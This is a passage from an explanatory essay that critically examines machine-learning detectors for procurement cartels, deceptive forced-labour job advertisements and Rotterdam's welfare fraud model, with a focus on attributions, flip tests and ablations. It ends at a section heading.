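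The case file describes a scheme called the battering ram, which FAS Russia explains in *The "ramming" pattern allowed an Orenburg firm to unlawfully win procurement*, a notice about a university cleaning contract. Two members of the cartel drive the price so low that honest firms lose interest. They then refuse the contract, or leave errors in their documents so that the buyer rejects them. A third member wins with a much higher bid. In Orenburg, two firms pushed the price down by 78% with bids they knew the buyer would have to reject, and their partner narrowly undercut the remaining honest bidder.

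In the Moscow auction, the four firms in the scheme bid 0.5%, 1%, 76% and 81% below the starting price, and the two lowest bids came within seconds of each other. The two smallest reductions match the first two bids in Efimov's chart, so the firms that made them were probably the intended winners, and the battering ram probably began with the third bid. If so, the largest attribution that Efimov discusses falls on the bid that started the scheme. The investigators' account is a real check on the explanation because they had evidence that was not available to the model, such as the firms' identities.

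The model could detect only part of the scheme, however. After two cuts of 0.5%, reaching 81% below the starting price takes at least 16 more bids of the largest size, but the inputs stop at the eleventh bid. They also leave out who made each bid and when, and whether the buyer later rejected it. Those facts distinguish a battering ram from a price war between honest firms. A real price war with the same first 11 bids would get the same score and attributions.

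A sudden drop in price can also occur when a cartel fails to rig a tender. Harrington and Imhof describe 139 Japanese paving tenders with a minimum and a maximum permitted bid. In 123 of them the winning bid was between 91% and 95% of the maximum, and in the other 16 it was exactly the minimum. A cartel had rigged the 123 tenders, but its members competed fiercely in the other 16, either because they had failed to agree or because an outsider had joined the tender.

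### A second flagged auction

In Efimov's other suspicious example, the price again fell quickly and the model again predicted a cartel, but the case file is harder to interpret. The passage Efimov quotes begins with the Novosibirsk antimonopoly office's view that two firms had used the battering ram, but according to the next sentence, the actions of the "respondents" show no signs of such a scheme. Efimov concludes that the firms did belong to a cartel but did not use the scheme in this auction.

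If that is right, the model reached the correct label for a doubtful reason. The auction is labelled a cartel because of the firms' wider conduct, but its high score came from a fast fall in price that was not part of a battering-ram scheme. The prediction still counts as a success in the accuracy figure. However, the sentence denying the scheme may be the office's summary of the firms' own defence, in which case the file could support the model. An auditor would have to read the whole decision to find out.

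The third example is an auction that the model classified as honest. Every bid in it lowered the price by exactly 0.5%, as the theory predicts.

### Prices, cuts and missing bids

Efimov's theory is about price cuts, but the model's inputs are prices, which reflect all the cuts made so far. Cuts of 0.5%, 0.5% and 5% bring the third bid to 94%, and so do three cuts of 2%, so a split that tests only the third bid sends both auctions down the same branch. To detect a large third cut, the trees have to combine the second and third bids, and the attribution for the third bid alone does not show whether they do.

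Because the bids are strongly correlated, an interventional attribution might also combine a third bid of 94% from one auction with a fourth bid of 98% from another, even though the price can never rise during an auction. Using the cuts as inputs would avoid this problem and match the theory better. It would also allow a flip test, such as changing the third cut from 0.5% to 5% in every auction.

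Another problem with padding short auctions is that it can reveal how many bids there were. Every real bid lowers the price by at least 0.5% of the starting price, so after 11 bids the price can be at most 94.5% of where it started. If the eleventh input is higher than that, the auction had fewer than 11 bids, and if the sixth is above 97%, it had fewer than six. A single split in a tree can therefore pick out many short auctions, and the attributions would credit a "sixth bid" that never took place.

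The number of bids in an auction may be good evidence of collusion, since one or two bids could be a sign that firms have agreed not to compete. But it would be different evidence from the size of the price cuts, and it is unclear how much Efimov's model relies on it. One check would be to train a model on the number of bids alone and compare its performance with that of Efimov's model, though a difference would be hard to establish with 12 test auctions.

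The SHAP library divides the model's output, which in Efimov's chart is the predicted probability for one auction, but Efimov also describes the Shapley values as dividing the accuracy of the prediction. The third bid's 25 points mean that it raised the predicted probability, and they would have been the same if the auction had been honest. Efimov would have needed a measure such as SAGE to find out whether the third bid makes the model more accurate.

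In the chart that combines all the auctions, the first, third, sixth and fourth bids have the largest effects, in that order. Efimov writes that these bids quite often helped the model to predict the class, but the chart shows only that they often moved the score. It also does not show the direction of the effects, so it cannot confirm that larger cuts generally raise the score.

The theory also gives no obvious reason why the third and sixth bids should matter more than the second and fifth, since an honest firm should make the smallest cut at every bid. The inputs are strongly correlated and there were only 28 training auctions, so the ranking may be largely due to chance. Efimov found that using more or fewer bids made no significant difference to the quality of the model, but that finding concerns accuracy rather than the ranking.

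Efimov also acknowledges that if a cartel knew how the model worked, it could evade detection by always making the smallest cut, and suggests adding the time of each bid to make this harder.

### Seventy-three cartels in seven countries

Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *Public procurement cartels*. They linked court and competition authority records on 73 cartels in Bulgaria, France, Hungary, Latvia, Portugal, Spain and Sweden to public contract data. The sample has 6,548 contracts that members won while their cartel was active and 9,068 that the same firms won after it ended.

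Comparing convicted firms with themselves over time is better than comparing them with random other firms, because a model cannot classify contracts correctly just by identifying the firm. The comparison still assumes that every contract won during the cartel was rigged and that the firms stopped colluding afterwards. Anything else that changed over the same years, including how officials recorded contracts, could help a model separate the cartel-period contracts from the later ones.

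The researchers tested several kinds of model in three ways. In the easiest test, the models were trained on other contracts from the same cartels. In the second, the training data included no contracts from the test cartels, and in the third, it included none from the test country.

| Test contracts | Random forest: accuracy | AUROC | Gradient boosting: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar cartels | 84.0% | 0.90 | 82.4% | 0.90 |
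| From new cartels | 71.6% | 0.66 | 72.2% | 0.71 |
| From a new country | 69.2% | 0.58 | 71.4% | 0.60 |

A random forest averages many separately grown trees, instead of adding trees that correct each other. It was the most accurate model for familiar cartels, but it wrongly flagged 43% of the non-cartel contracts in the second task, which is the one an authority faces when looking for undiscovered cartels. This drop in accuracy also casts doubt on Efimov's result, because one Russian case can cover several auctions, and Efimov does not mention keeping auctions from the same case together when splitting them into training and test sets.

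Even the 72% is not much better than guessing from the country alone. The share of cartel contracts in the sample ranges from 10% in France to 60% in Spain, so always guessing the more common label in each country would be right for 68% of all the contracts. Country was not an input to the forest, but other inputs might partly reveal it. For example, the Swedish data have no prices relative to the buyer's estimate. Fazekas and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by treating missing values differently and by measuring inputs relative to the national average, and the results hardly changed.

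They conclude that the accuracy in new countries suggests the models have learned general patterns of collusion. The tree models' AUROC of 0.58 to 0.60 is weak support for this, because it means they rank a cartel contract above a non-cartel one only slightly more often than chance.

They also applied the random forest to 3.3 million contracts and inferred that about a third may have gone to colluding firms. The average predicted probability was 44%, close to the 42% share of cartel contracts in the training data. A model that could not distinguish cartel contracts from others would give every contract a probability near that share, so these probabilities are a poor guide to how common cartels are.

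### Did the indicators behave as predicted?

Fazekas and colleagues set out what different cartel strategies should look like before examining what the random forest had learned. Firms can withhold bids, submit bids meant to lose, or bid jointly. They can then share the profits through subcontracts or by taking turns to win. Some of these strategies lower the number of bids and others raise it.

The researchers ranked the inputs with a form of split gain and mostly judged the direction of their effects from partial dependence plots. To draw such a plot, a program gives every contract the same value of one input, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the model's scores, then repeats this for other values of that input. Like interventional attribution, the method can create unrealistic combinations of input values when inputs are correlated. The researchers published one plot of Shapley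 values, for the number of markets in which a firm won contracts.

Apart from the sector and the size of the firm, four kinds of indicator mattered most.

- **Benford's law.** In many collections of numbers, the first digit is most often 1 and least often 9. Contract prices that depart from this pattern may be artificial. As predicted, larger departures raised the score, by about 20 percentage points once they had passed a threshold.
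- **Number of bids.** Both very few and very many bids raised the score, with a stronger effect for many. This fits a mixture of cartels that hold back bids and cartels that submit sham ones.
- **Number of markets.** Firms that won contracts in few markets, relative to how many contracts they won, had higher scores. This matches the prediction that cartel members stay out of one another's markets. There was a weaker rise at the other end. The plot of Shapley values adds that firms which moved from many markets to few also tended to have high scores.
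- **Number of buyers.** The researchers expected firms to sell to more buyers after a cartel had ended, so few buyers should raise the score. The published plot shows high scores at both ends.

The last result deserves caution. According to a footnote, the plot uses the previous year's number of buyers because it fits the theory better. The current year's number influences the model more, but the score mostly rises with it, which is the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They disclosed the choice and put the other plot in an appendix, but a reader of only the main text would count the indicator as a success.

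The number of bids is weaker support for the theory than the Benford result, because a theory that allows for both too few and too many bids is hard to contradict. A stronger test would have used what the court had established about each cartel's methods to predict the direction separately, then checked whether the predictions were attributed to low numbers of bids for cartels that suppressed bids and to high numbers for cartels that used sham bids.

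### What losing bids reveal

Most of the seven countries do not publish the prices of losing bids, so Fazekas and colleagues could not use many of the best-known signs of collusion, which measure how the bids in one tender are spread. The simplest is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average. Another is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring losing bids. A high ratio means that the winning bid is set apart from a cluster of losing bids, as one would expect if the losing bids were shams.

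If the bids in a rigged tender are 100, 108, 109 and 110, the coefficient of variation is 0.043. The two lowest bids are 8 apart and successive losing bids are 1 apart, so the ratio of these gaps is 8. In a competitive tender with bids of 100, 103, 112 and 121, the coefficient is 0.087 and the ratio is 0.33.

Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025), in *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, calculated such measures for 13 markets in seven countries. The table gives the medians for five of these markets. The Swiss markets are in construction, and the Brazilian contracts are for oil infrastructure.

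| Market | Coefficient of variation: cartel | Competitive | Gap ratio: cartel | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland A | 0.046 | 0.065 | 1.20 | 0.85 |
| Switzerland B | 0.023 | 0.078 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Switzerland C | 0.060 | 0.099 | 1.25 | 0.82 |
| Switzerland D | 0.031 | 0.083 | 5.04 | 0.72 |
| Brazil | 0.061 | 0.161 | 2.00 | 1.15 |

Both signs match the theory's predictions in all five markets. This is better evidence than a plausible ranking of inputs, because the predictions could have failed in any of the markets.

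However, the levels differ greatly, and a decision tree compares inputs with fixed thresholds. In Switzerland B, a cut-off of 0.05 for the coefficient of variation would catch more than three quarters of the cartel's tenders and clear more than three quarters of the competitive ones. In Brazil, the same cut-off would miss more than three quarters of the rigged tenders. A tree trained in one country would therefore fail in the other, even though the relationship has the same direction in both.

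Bidders outside the cartel also weaken the signs of collusion, because their honest bids disturb the pattern the cartel has arranged. Imhof and colleagues cite earlier Swiss work in which accuracy was 84% when every bidder belonged to the cartel, but between 61% and 77% when only some did.

### Moving a model to another market

A model trained on tenders from one country can be less accurate in another because auction rules differ. *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels* reports that models trained and tested on tenders from Okinawa, Japan, were right 88% to 93% of the time. Accuracy fell substantially when models were trained on Swiss tenders and tested on Japanese ones, or vice versa, because some measures of competitive Japanese tenders resemble those of Swiss cartels.

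Hermstrüwer and Imhof explain in *Cross-Jurisdictional Machine Predictions in Antitrust* that Japanese rules set upper and lower limits on bids, which pushes even competitive bids close together. A model that has learned elsewhere to associate a narrow spread with collusion therefore raises many false alarms in Japan. The attributions would correctly show that the spread drives the score in the direction theory predicts, but the spread would be poor evidence of collusion.

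Researchers trained boosted trees and random forests on nearly 30,000 bids from six countries, each time leaving out one jurisdiction for testing. For Finland, the models classified 76% of bids correctly using measures of single tenders, and nearly 90% after adding measures of how each firm bid across many tenders. Accuracy was above 75% for Sweden and Switzerland. All three markets mainly involve road construction and have similar rules. An authority might not get the full benefit of the added measures, though, because some of them average a firm's behaviour over all its recorded tenders, including those held after the tender being classified.

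Imhof and colleagues used a neural network that draws directly on the links between tenders. It treats each tender as a point in a network and connects tenders that share many bidders and took place at around the same time. The measures for one tender influence the classification of its neighbours. In tests on eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, each left out of training in turn, the average accuracy was 91%, compared with 76% for an older combination of models that examined tenders separately. With Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the figures were 84% and 74%.

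The 91% is probably too optimistic because it is the best result from more than thirty combinations of settings, which the researchers compared on the same markets they used for testing. Other combinations averaged as little as 79%. An authority screening a new market would not know in advance which settings would work best.

Some apparent errors may be the result of wrong labels. In one Okinawan market, the network classified 36 of 143 supposedly competitive tenders as collusive, and earlier research had suggested that bid rigging continued there after the investigation. In Switzerland C, it classified 76 of 262 cartel tenders as competitive. Outsiders had submitted 44% of the bids there during the cartel period, and cartel members sometimes chose to compete when they expected many rivals. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the errors, and only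 new evidence about particular tenders could show which labels are wrong.

Models do worst when applied to a different industry from the one they were trained on. Hermstrüwer and Imhof found that models trained mainly on construction failed to detect the Brazilian oil cartel, because bids for large, complicated projects vary widely even when firms collude. The models did worse than chance on a cartel that supplied milk to schools in Ohio. Its members mostly divided up the market and avoided bidding against one another, so there were few bids to compare.

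The neural network also failed on the Ohio tenders. Its accuracy was 62%, but it flagged only 44 of the 200 collusive tenders (22%) and 186 of the 692 competitive ones (27%), so it was slightly more likely to flag a competitive tender than a collusive one. More than three quarters of the Ohio tenders in the sample had just three bids, the minimum the program needed to calculate all its measures, and the bids in collusive tenders did not differ clearly from those in competitive ones.

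The OECD notes that no single screen can identify every kind of violation, because each relies on assumptions about how a market works and how offenders behave in it. Before using a model in a new market, an authority could check those assumptions, even without known cartels, by comparing the number and spread of bids with those in the training data. If most tenders have only three bids, or the rules force bids close together, attributions will still show which inputs contributed to each score, but they won't show that those inputs are no longer reliable signs of collusion.

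## Detecting job advertisements that lead to forced labour

Some recruiters draw people into forced labour with job advertisements that make false promises about pay and conditions. Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment*, trained a boosted model to recognise such advertisements, and report that they stated three predictions before fitting it. The model ranked its test cases almost perfectly, and its most influential input fits one of the predictions. But the legitimate advertisements came from reputable employers who seem to have been hiring mostly in their own countries, so the model may partly have learned to recognise jobs abroad and employers with little money.

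### Advertisements with known outcomes

Researchers rarely have confirmed cases of forced labour. *Online labor trafficking and machine learning* (Pradhan and Shehory, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that the most persistent gap in work on recruitment was the lack of any check against confirmed cases. Researchers instead use substitutes such as suspicious wages, so a model's accuracy measures only how well it agrees with the substitute.

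Siraj and colleagues obtained 164 deceptive advertisements from two anti-slavery organisations, Causeway in the United Kingdom and Migration Dristi in Nepal and Bangladesh. In each case, someone had taken the advertised job and ended up in conditions that met the International Labour Organization's indicators of forced labour, such as debt bondage or withheld wages. The organisations supplied this judgement but not the case files. For comparison, the researchers collected 300 advertisements from employers whose reputation and legal compliance the organisations' experts had checked. The 464 advertisements cover nine countries of origin and 21 industries.

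A program turned each advertisement into 154 inputs. Sixty describe the text, including its readability, its grammar errors and whether it mentions visas. The other 94 describe the image, including its colours, its sharpness and the objects in it. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 371 advertisements and tested it on the other 93, of which 33 were deceptive. Only 131 of the training advertisements were deceptive, so the researchers balanced the two classes by adding 109 artificial deceptive advertisements, made by blending the inputs of real deceptive ones.

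### Three predictions from signalling theory

Signalling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973, explains when a message is credible. Suppose a polished advertisement brings any employer extra applicants worth £500. If it costs an honest employer £100 to produce and an exploiter £1,000, only the honest employer will produce one, and jobseekers can treat polish as a sign of honesty. If it costs both almost nothing, the result is what economists call a pooling equilibrium, in which both produce one and jobseekers can't use polish to tell them apart.

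Siraj and colleagues argue that online recruitment is close to this second outcome, because an exploiter can cheaply copy any one feature of an honest advertisement. But they think exploiters lack the resources to copy every feature well at once. They derive three predictions:

1. Features that are costly to fake, such as sophisticated vocabulary, job-specific content and good images, should carry more weight in the model than features that are cheap to fix, such as spelling.
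2. Text and images together should work at least as well as either alone, but combining them should not bring a large extra gain.
3. A model should separate the two kinds of advertisement much better than chance.

A prediction stated in advance is a test only if the result could contradict it. Almost any difference between the two groups, even an accidental one, would confirm the third prediction. The second prediction is not much riskier, because extra inputs seldom harm a model much and a model already close to the maximum AUROC cannot improve much. The first prediction is the most useful for judging attributions, although it gives only examples of costly and cheap features and does not classify all 154 inputs.

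It is also unclear how much of the results the researchers had seen when they made the three predictions. They report other expectations that failed and are not among the three. They had expected images to matter more than text, and deceptive advertisements to use manipulative language, but urgent wording appeared in 38.0% of the legitimate advertisements and 27.4% of the deceptive ones. They deserve credit for reporting these failures, but readers can't tell when they settled on the final three.

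Three of the researchers also worked on a related project, which the Leeds Institute for Data Analytics describes on an undated web page, *Spotting high-risk job ads on social media to mitigate labour exploitation*. The most influential input in that project's random forest was "word length", which could mean the length of the words or of the whole advertisement. If the project came first, the team may already have had a reason to expect vocabulary to matter. With a dated public list of the inputs and the expected direction of each one's effect, readers could have checked what the team expected and when.

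### A queue of 93 advertisements

The model's AUROC on the test advertisements was 0.992, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.978 to 1.000. It flagged all 33 deceptive advertisements, and the published scores imply that it also flagged four of the 60 legitimate ones. The average AUROC in repeated cross-validation was 0.982, so the result did not depend on one favourable split. However, every split came from the same collection of advertisements, so any flaw in that collection would affect them all.

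Siraj and colleagues then simulated an analyst who reviews the test advertisements in order of priority. They compared the model's order with a random order and with a simple rule that counts risk keywords.

| | Model | Keyword count | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertisements found in the first 33 reviews | 30 | 16 | about 12 |
| Reviews needed to find 90% of them | 32 | 79 | 83 |
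| Reviews needed to find all of them | 37 | 89 | 91 |

The researchers conclude that the model reduces the analyst's work by a factor of 2.5, but they compare it with a keyword rule, which is a weak baseline. The rule gives an advertisement a point for each kind of wording on a list, and the list includes urgency and references to money, both of which were more common in legitimate advertisements. A logistic regression on the same kinds of keywords, which could give such wording a negative weight, reached an AUROC of 0.867, so its queue would have been a fairer comparison.

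More than a third of the advertisements in the simulated queue were deceptive. On a job site where 1% were deceptive, only 13% of the model's alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

### The five most influential inputs

The researchers computed attributions with TreeSHAP and ranked the inputs by mean absolute attribution over the test advertisements. These means are in log-odds, so readability's value of 1.853 corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by about six.

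| Input | Mean absolute attribution | Explanation in the paper | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability index | 1.853 | Exploiters lack professional writing skills | Yes |
| Risk keywords per word | 1.227 | Exploiters must mention visas and permits | Partly |
| Mention of visa sponsorship | 0.882 | The same | Partly |
| Average red intensity | 0.535 | Possibly templates in warning colours | No |
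| Number of distinct colours | 0.474 | Professional designs have richer palettes | Loosely |

**Readability.** The Coleman-Liau index estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. It rises with the number of letters per word and falls with the number of sentences per hundred words. Adding half a letter to the average word length raises the index by almost three grades. Deceptive advertisements scored 1.21 standard deviations lower than legitimate ones, the largest such difference among the text inputs. The rate of spelling errors did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both results fit the first prediction.

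Grammar fits the argument about cost less well. Deceptive advertisements had 0.55 standard deviations more grammar errors, although a proofreader can correct grammar about as easily as spelling. Language models also weaken the argument, because they can now supply a professional vocabulary for almost nothing. Siraj and colleagues name vocabulary as the signal most vulnerable to this.

The index was designed for English, but the researchers extracted the text with software that reads Hindi, Urdu, Bangla and English. If the two groups contain different mixtures of languages, the index will partly reflect that difference. The index also depends on full stops, which advertisements laid out as lists often omit.

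Visa or sponsorship terms appeared in 48.8% of deceptive advertisements and 3.7% of legitimate ones. The first prediction includes job-specific content because exploiters would find it hard to fake, but "visa sponsorship" is easy to write. The paper instead attributes the pattern to exploiters who recruit across borders and would lose their audience if they left visas out. The prediction therefore covers the topic but does not clearly imply that these words should raise the score.

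The two keyword inputs also overlap, since the density measure counts visa terms among its risk keywords. The model's division of credit between them may therefore be partly arbitrary. Deceptive advertisements were shorter too, so the same number of keywords gives them a higher density.

None of the predictions involves red intensity. The suggestion that it "may reflect warning-palette templates" appears only alongside the result, and it fits poorly with the theory, because an exploiter imitating an honest employer has no obvious reason to choose warning colours. The input also doesn't measure how red an image looks. A white pixel has the same red value as a pure red one, so a pale image has a high average red value.

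The first prediction included image quality, and the deceptive images were indeed less sharp, by 0.51 standard deviations. But the two highest-ranked image inputs describe colour, which separated the groups less well than sharpness and texture did when the researchers compared the inputs one at a time. The trees may be using red to correct another input, such as overall brightness. The paper treats a large number of distinct colours as professional, but a designer might equally say that professionals use few. Since either direction is plausible, the prediction should specify one before anyone sees the data.

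### Category shares and performance losses

Siraj and colleagues also report each input category's share of the total attribution. A category's share is the sum of its inputs' mean absolute attributions divided by the sum for all 154 inputs. Text quality has the largest share at 22.3%, followed by simple colour and brightness measures at 18.9%. Psychological triggers, such as urgency, have only 0.7%.

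Summing the mean absolute attributions in each category can overstate a category's influence, because attributions with opposite signs may cancel out. Suppose a model has two image inputs and one text input. For one advertisement, the image inputs have attributions of +0.6 and −0.6 and the text input has +0.5. For another, the image inputs have −0.4 and +0.4 and the text input has −0.5. Each input has a mean absolute attribution of 0.5, so images get two thirds of the total. But the image attributions cancel out in both advertisements, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the text input. To avoid this, the analyst can add the signed attributions within each category for each advertisement, then average the absolute values of those sums across advertisements.

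The table compares the category shares with an ablation, in which the researchers trained separate models on text or images alone.

| Inputs | Number | Share of attributions | AUROC with only these inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 60 | 63.9% | 0.967 |
| Images | 94 | 36.0% | 0.866 |
| Both | 154 | 100% | 0.992 |

Images account for 36.0% of the attributions, but leaving them out lowers the AUROC by only 0.025. Both can be true because attributions describe how the existing model arrives at its scores, while ablation measures how well a new model performs without some of the inputs, and the new model can rely more on those that remain. An auditor therefore needs attributions to find out what drives the scores of a detector in use, while a developer needs the ablation to decide whether images are worth processing.

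A small loss in AUROC can also mean a large increase in ranking errors. The test set has 33 × 60 = 1,980 pairs of one deceptive and one legitimate advertisement. The text model puts about 65 pairs in the wrong order and the combined model about 16, so adding images removes three quarters of the remaining errors. Some of that gain may come from a change of algorithm, because the best text model was a logistic regression and the best combined model was XGBoost. The researchers express each AUROC as a percentage of the best one, which gives 97% for text and 87% for images, on a scale where a random order would score 50%.

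The ablation agrees with the second prediction but doesn't test the theory behind it. The theory was that exploiters cannot keep up the quality of text and images at the same time, so the two should often be inconsistent, for example when polished text appears beside a blurred photograph. None of the results isolates that inconsistency, and the AUROCs would be the same if text and images each added some information separately. Attributions for pairs of one text input and one image input would test the theory more directly.

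### Differences that have nothing to do with deception

Attribution and ablation both assign importance to any difference that helps separate the two groups, even if it comes from how the groups were assembled.

Visa wording is the clearest case, because the model may be using it to tell jobs abroad from jobs at home. Siraj and colleagues describe the deceptive and legitimate advertisements as similar in industry, migration route and skill level. Yet they explain the visa result by saying that exploiters advertise jobs that require migration, whereas legitimate employers advertising domestic jobs hardly ever mention visas. If the migration routes matched, many of the legitimate employers would also have been hiring from abroad, but work permits appeared in 28.7% of the deceptive advertisements and in none of the 300 legitimate ones. Aeroplanes appeared in 4.9% of the deceptive images and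 in none of the legitimate ones. A legitimate care home that sponsors foreign nurses could therefore get a high score for saying so in its advertisement.

Plain vocabulary and poor images may show that an employer lacks resources rather than honesty. In the example with the £1,000 advertisement, polish was a sign of honesty only because honest employers could produce it more cheaply. A small farm or family restaurant with no designer or copywriter may face the same £1,000 cost as the exploiter, and would then make the same decision. The researchers acknowledge that their model may flag small businesses, charities and employers in poorer countries for this reason. They chose the legitimate group for its good reputation and compliance, so it probably contains few such employers.

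The image files may also have reached the collection in different ways. The paper suggests that the blurred images are screenshots or heavily compressed graphics. A worker may have saved a screenshot of an advertisement and forwarded it to a caseworker, and each step would have reduced its sharpness. If the legitimate advertisements came straight from employers, their images would be sharper whether or not the employers were honest. Compression also changes the number of distinct colours. This explanation is hard to check because the researchers kept no systematic record of the platforms the advertisements came from.

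Blurring could also affect the text inputs, because software extracted the text from the images. If the software splits long words when an image is unclear, the readability index falls. Some of the 63.9% attributed to text might then be due to image quality.

*The Trafficker's Pitch* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study with a similar weakness. The researchers collected 85,841 job advertisements and labelled one as risky if its phone number also appeared on an escort site. Their combined classifier marked 9,558 of 16,041 massage advertisements as risky, but only 262 of 37,246 for clerical work. A model could do well on these labels largely by recognising massage work. The researchers warn that legitimate businesses may share phone numbers across sites and that false alarms may fall disproportionately on the massage industry. Siraj and colleagues have much better evidence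 for their deceptive cases, whose outcomes were verified, but this does not make their comparison group representative.

The related Leeds project suggests how much the comparison group can affect accuracy. It used advertisements with unknown outcomes instead of vetted ones. Its model found 77% of the exploitative advertisements and cleared 68% of the others, for an accuracy of 70%. The newer study's accuracy averaged 94% in cross-validation. The comparison group is only one possible reason for the gap, because the projects also used different inputs and algorithms, and some of the unknown advertisements may have been exploitative.

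Pradhan and Shehory give a more general reason to doubt near-perfect results. Coercion, debt bondage and the confiscation of documents happen after recruitment, so an advertisement can't contain them, and a deceptive advertisement has to look lawful. They conclude that the signal is weak because of the nature of the offence. An AUROC of 0.992 could mean that advertisements contain more signal than Pradhan and Shehory think, but an easy comparison would also produce a score that high.

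### Harder legitimate examples

Siraj and colleagues concede that their choice of legitimate employers may make the two groups look easier to tell apart than they are. They say that their correlations do not establish causes, that patterns from 2022 to 2024 may not last, and that nobody has yet checked whether the model treats nationalities, sectors or employer sizes unequally. They recommend that a high score lead to further checks on the employer rather than automatic removal of the advertisement. Before any deployment, they want the model tested on legitimate examples that are harder to distinguish from forced-labour cases, with false-alarm rates reported separately for different types of employer.

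The most informative examples would each remove one of the alternative explanations:

- advertisements from honest employers who recruit on the same migration routes and sponsor visas;
- advertisements from small, honest employers with plain wording and home-made images;
- legitimate advertisements that workers saved and forwarded in the same way as the deceptive ones;
- advertisements for the same jobs, in the same languages and from the same websites as the deceptive ones.

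An auditor could run some checks without collecting new cases. One is to add an offer of visa sponsorship to each of the 60 legitimate test advertisements, recalculate all the inputs that depend on the wording, and count how many advertisements become alerts. This flip test changes the advertisement itself, so the visa flag and the keyword density change together. Another check is to compress the legitimate images to the quality of a forwarded screenshot, extract the text again, and see whether the readability index and the scores change.

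If either change turns many honest advertisements into alerts, the attributions were right about what the model uses, but the visa wording or the image quality is poor evidence of forced labour. If few honest advertisements become alerts, and the model also performs well on the harder examples, the readability result will support the first prediction much more strongly than it does now.

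## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a boosted model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists obtained the model and its training data, then tested it by changing one characteristic at a time for thousands of people. This test measures something different from a Shapley value, and either can mislead when about twenty inputs record nearly the same fact. Amsterdam later built a model that people could read directly, but the model still showed bias in a trial.

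### Thirty thousand people on a list

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. The consulting firm Accenture helped the city build its welfare fraud model, and the city took over development in 2018. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the version used in 2020 and 2021. That version had 315 inputs and 500 trees, each with up to nine forks. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, debts, language skills and dozens of counts of appointments and messages.

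Another 54 inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article by Lighthouse and WIRED republished by the Pulitzer Center. Some comment fields became a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if not. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore affected the score in the same way as the opposite comment.

The city ranked all recipients by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those at the top. It could skip people it had investigated recently, so anyone in the top 10% was at risk of investigation. Some investigations only checked documents, while others included home visits. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores since 2018 and that hundreds had lost their benefits.

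Lighthouse sent more than a hundred public records requests to authorities in eight countries. Rotterdam released its code early but held back the model file, arguing that fraudsters could use it to lower their scores. The reporters replied that people can hardly change the inputs that matter most, such as their age. The city released the file days after an appeal hearing in September 2022, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). It never agreed to release the training data, but it sent a web page of charts whose source code contained all the records, without names. The records also lacked the labels that would have shown who had broken the rules.

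By then the city had stopped using the model. In 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit had warned that inputs on language skills could lead to discrimination. External auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them, the Pulitzer Center reports. The city changed the inputs four times, but its own tests still found some groups over-represented among the highest scores, and it suspended the model in 2021. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives February 2022 as the official end date and says the city abandoned a replacement because it could not rule out bias.

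The same entry states that the model did not process age or health status. But age was the most important input in the model the city handed over, and the inputs also included recipients' mental health history.

### Fifty-two young people

In the city's own ranking, age was nearly three times as important as the next input. If the ranking used split gain, as boosting software commonly does, it did not show whether youth or old age raised the score. To find out, Lighthouse set everyone's age to the same value and averaged the scores, repeating this at ten-year intervals. The average score rose from 0.45 to 0.559 as the age was lowered.

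The training data contained 12,707 people, of whom only 52 were under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880. Those 52 were not a random sample, because the city also chose people through tips and checks on particular groups. Even if they had been, and half had broken the rules, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 36% to 64%.

According to the joint article, the sample was so small that it was effectively useless. That is fair for people under 27, but the model could learn how risk varies with age from more than 12,600 older people, so part of the trend may be sound. However, trees cannot continue a trend below their lowest age cut-off. A 22-year-old therefore gets the same score steps as the youngest group the trees distinguish, which may consist mostly of people around 30.

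Attributions would have correctly shown that youth raised the score, but not how few people the model had learned this from. Averaging them over the training data would also have given very little weight to young people, who made up 0.4% of those records but about 7% of the people the city was scoring.

### Comparing groups and flipping inputs

The reporters ran two tests. In the first, they scored the unaltered training data and compared the shares of different groups, such as men and women, above a high-risk line, set so that 10% of all records were above it. In the second, the flip test, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both.

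| | Groups as they are | Flip test |
|---|---|---|
| Parents above the line, relative to the overall 10% | almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Language requirement not passed, compared with passed | almost 2 times | over 1.5 times |
| Poor Dutch on all proficiency inputs, compared with strong Dutch | not given | 2.22 times |
| Women above the line, compared with men | higher, no ratio given | 1.25 times |
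| Women's average score minus men's | 0.01 | almost 0.02 |

The figures for parents, unlike the others, are relative to the overall share above the line. If everyone had one child, 10.9% would be above the line, which is 1.09 times the overall share. The ratio for women compares the share if everyone were a woman (11.3%) with the share if everyone were a man (9.0%).

Being a parent explains only a small part of parents' high scores. Most of the excess came from inputs that tend to go with parenthood, and Lighthouse gives having been in a relationship as an example.

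In the flip test, changing a man to a woman raised the score by almost 0.02, but real women scored on average only 0.01 higher than real men. Women's other inputs must therefore have lowered their scores by about 0.01 relative to men's. Lighthouse suggests that women may have had better Dutch, though it did not establish this. In an artificial data set that the reporters generated to resemble the training data, men were slightly more likely than women to score above the cutoff, yet changing a man to a woman still raised the score in the flip test.

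An auditor who compared only men and women as groups could therefore have concluded that the model barely used gender, or even that it favoured women. But that comparison is still necessary for estimating how many women will face an investigation, because it includes the effects of their other characteristics.

### One contribution out of 315

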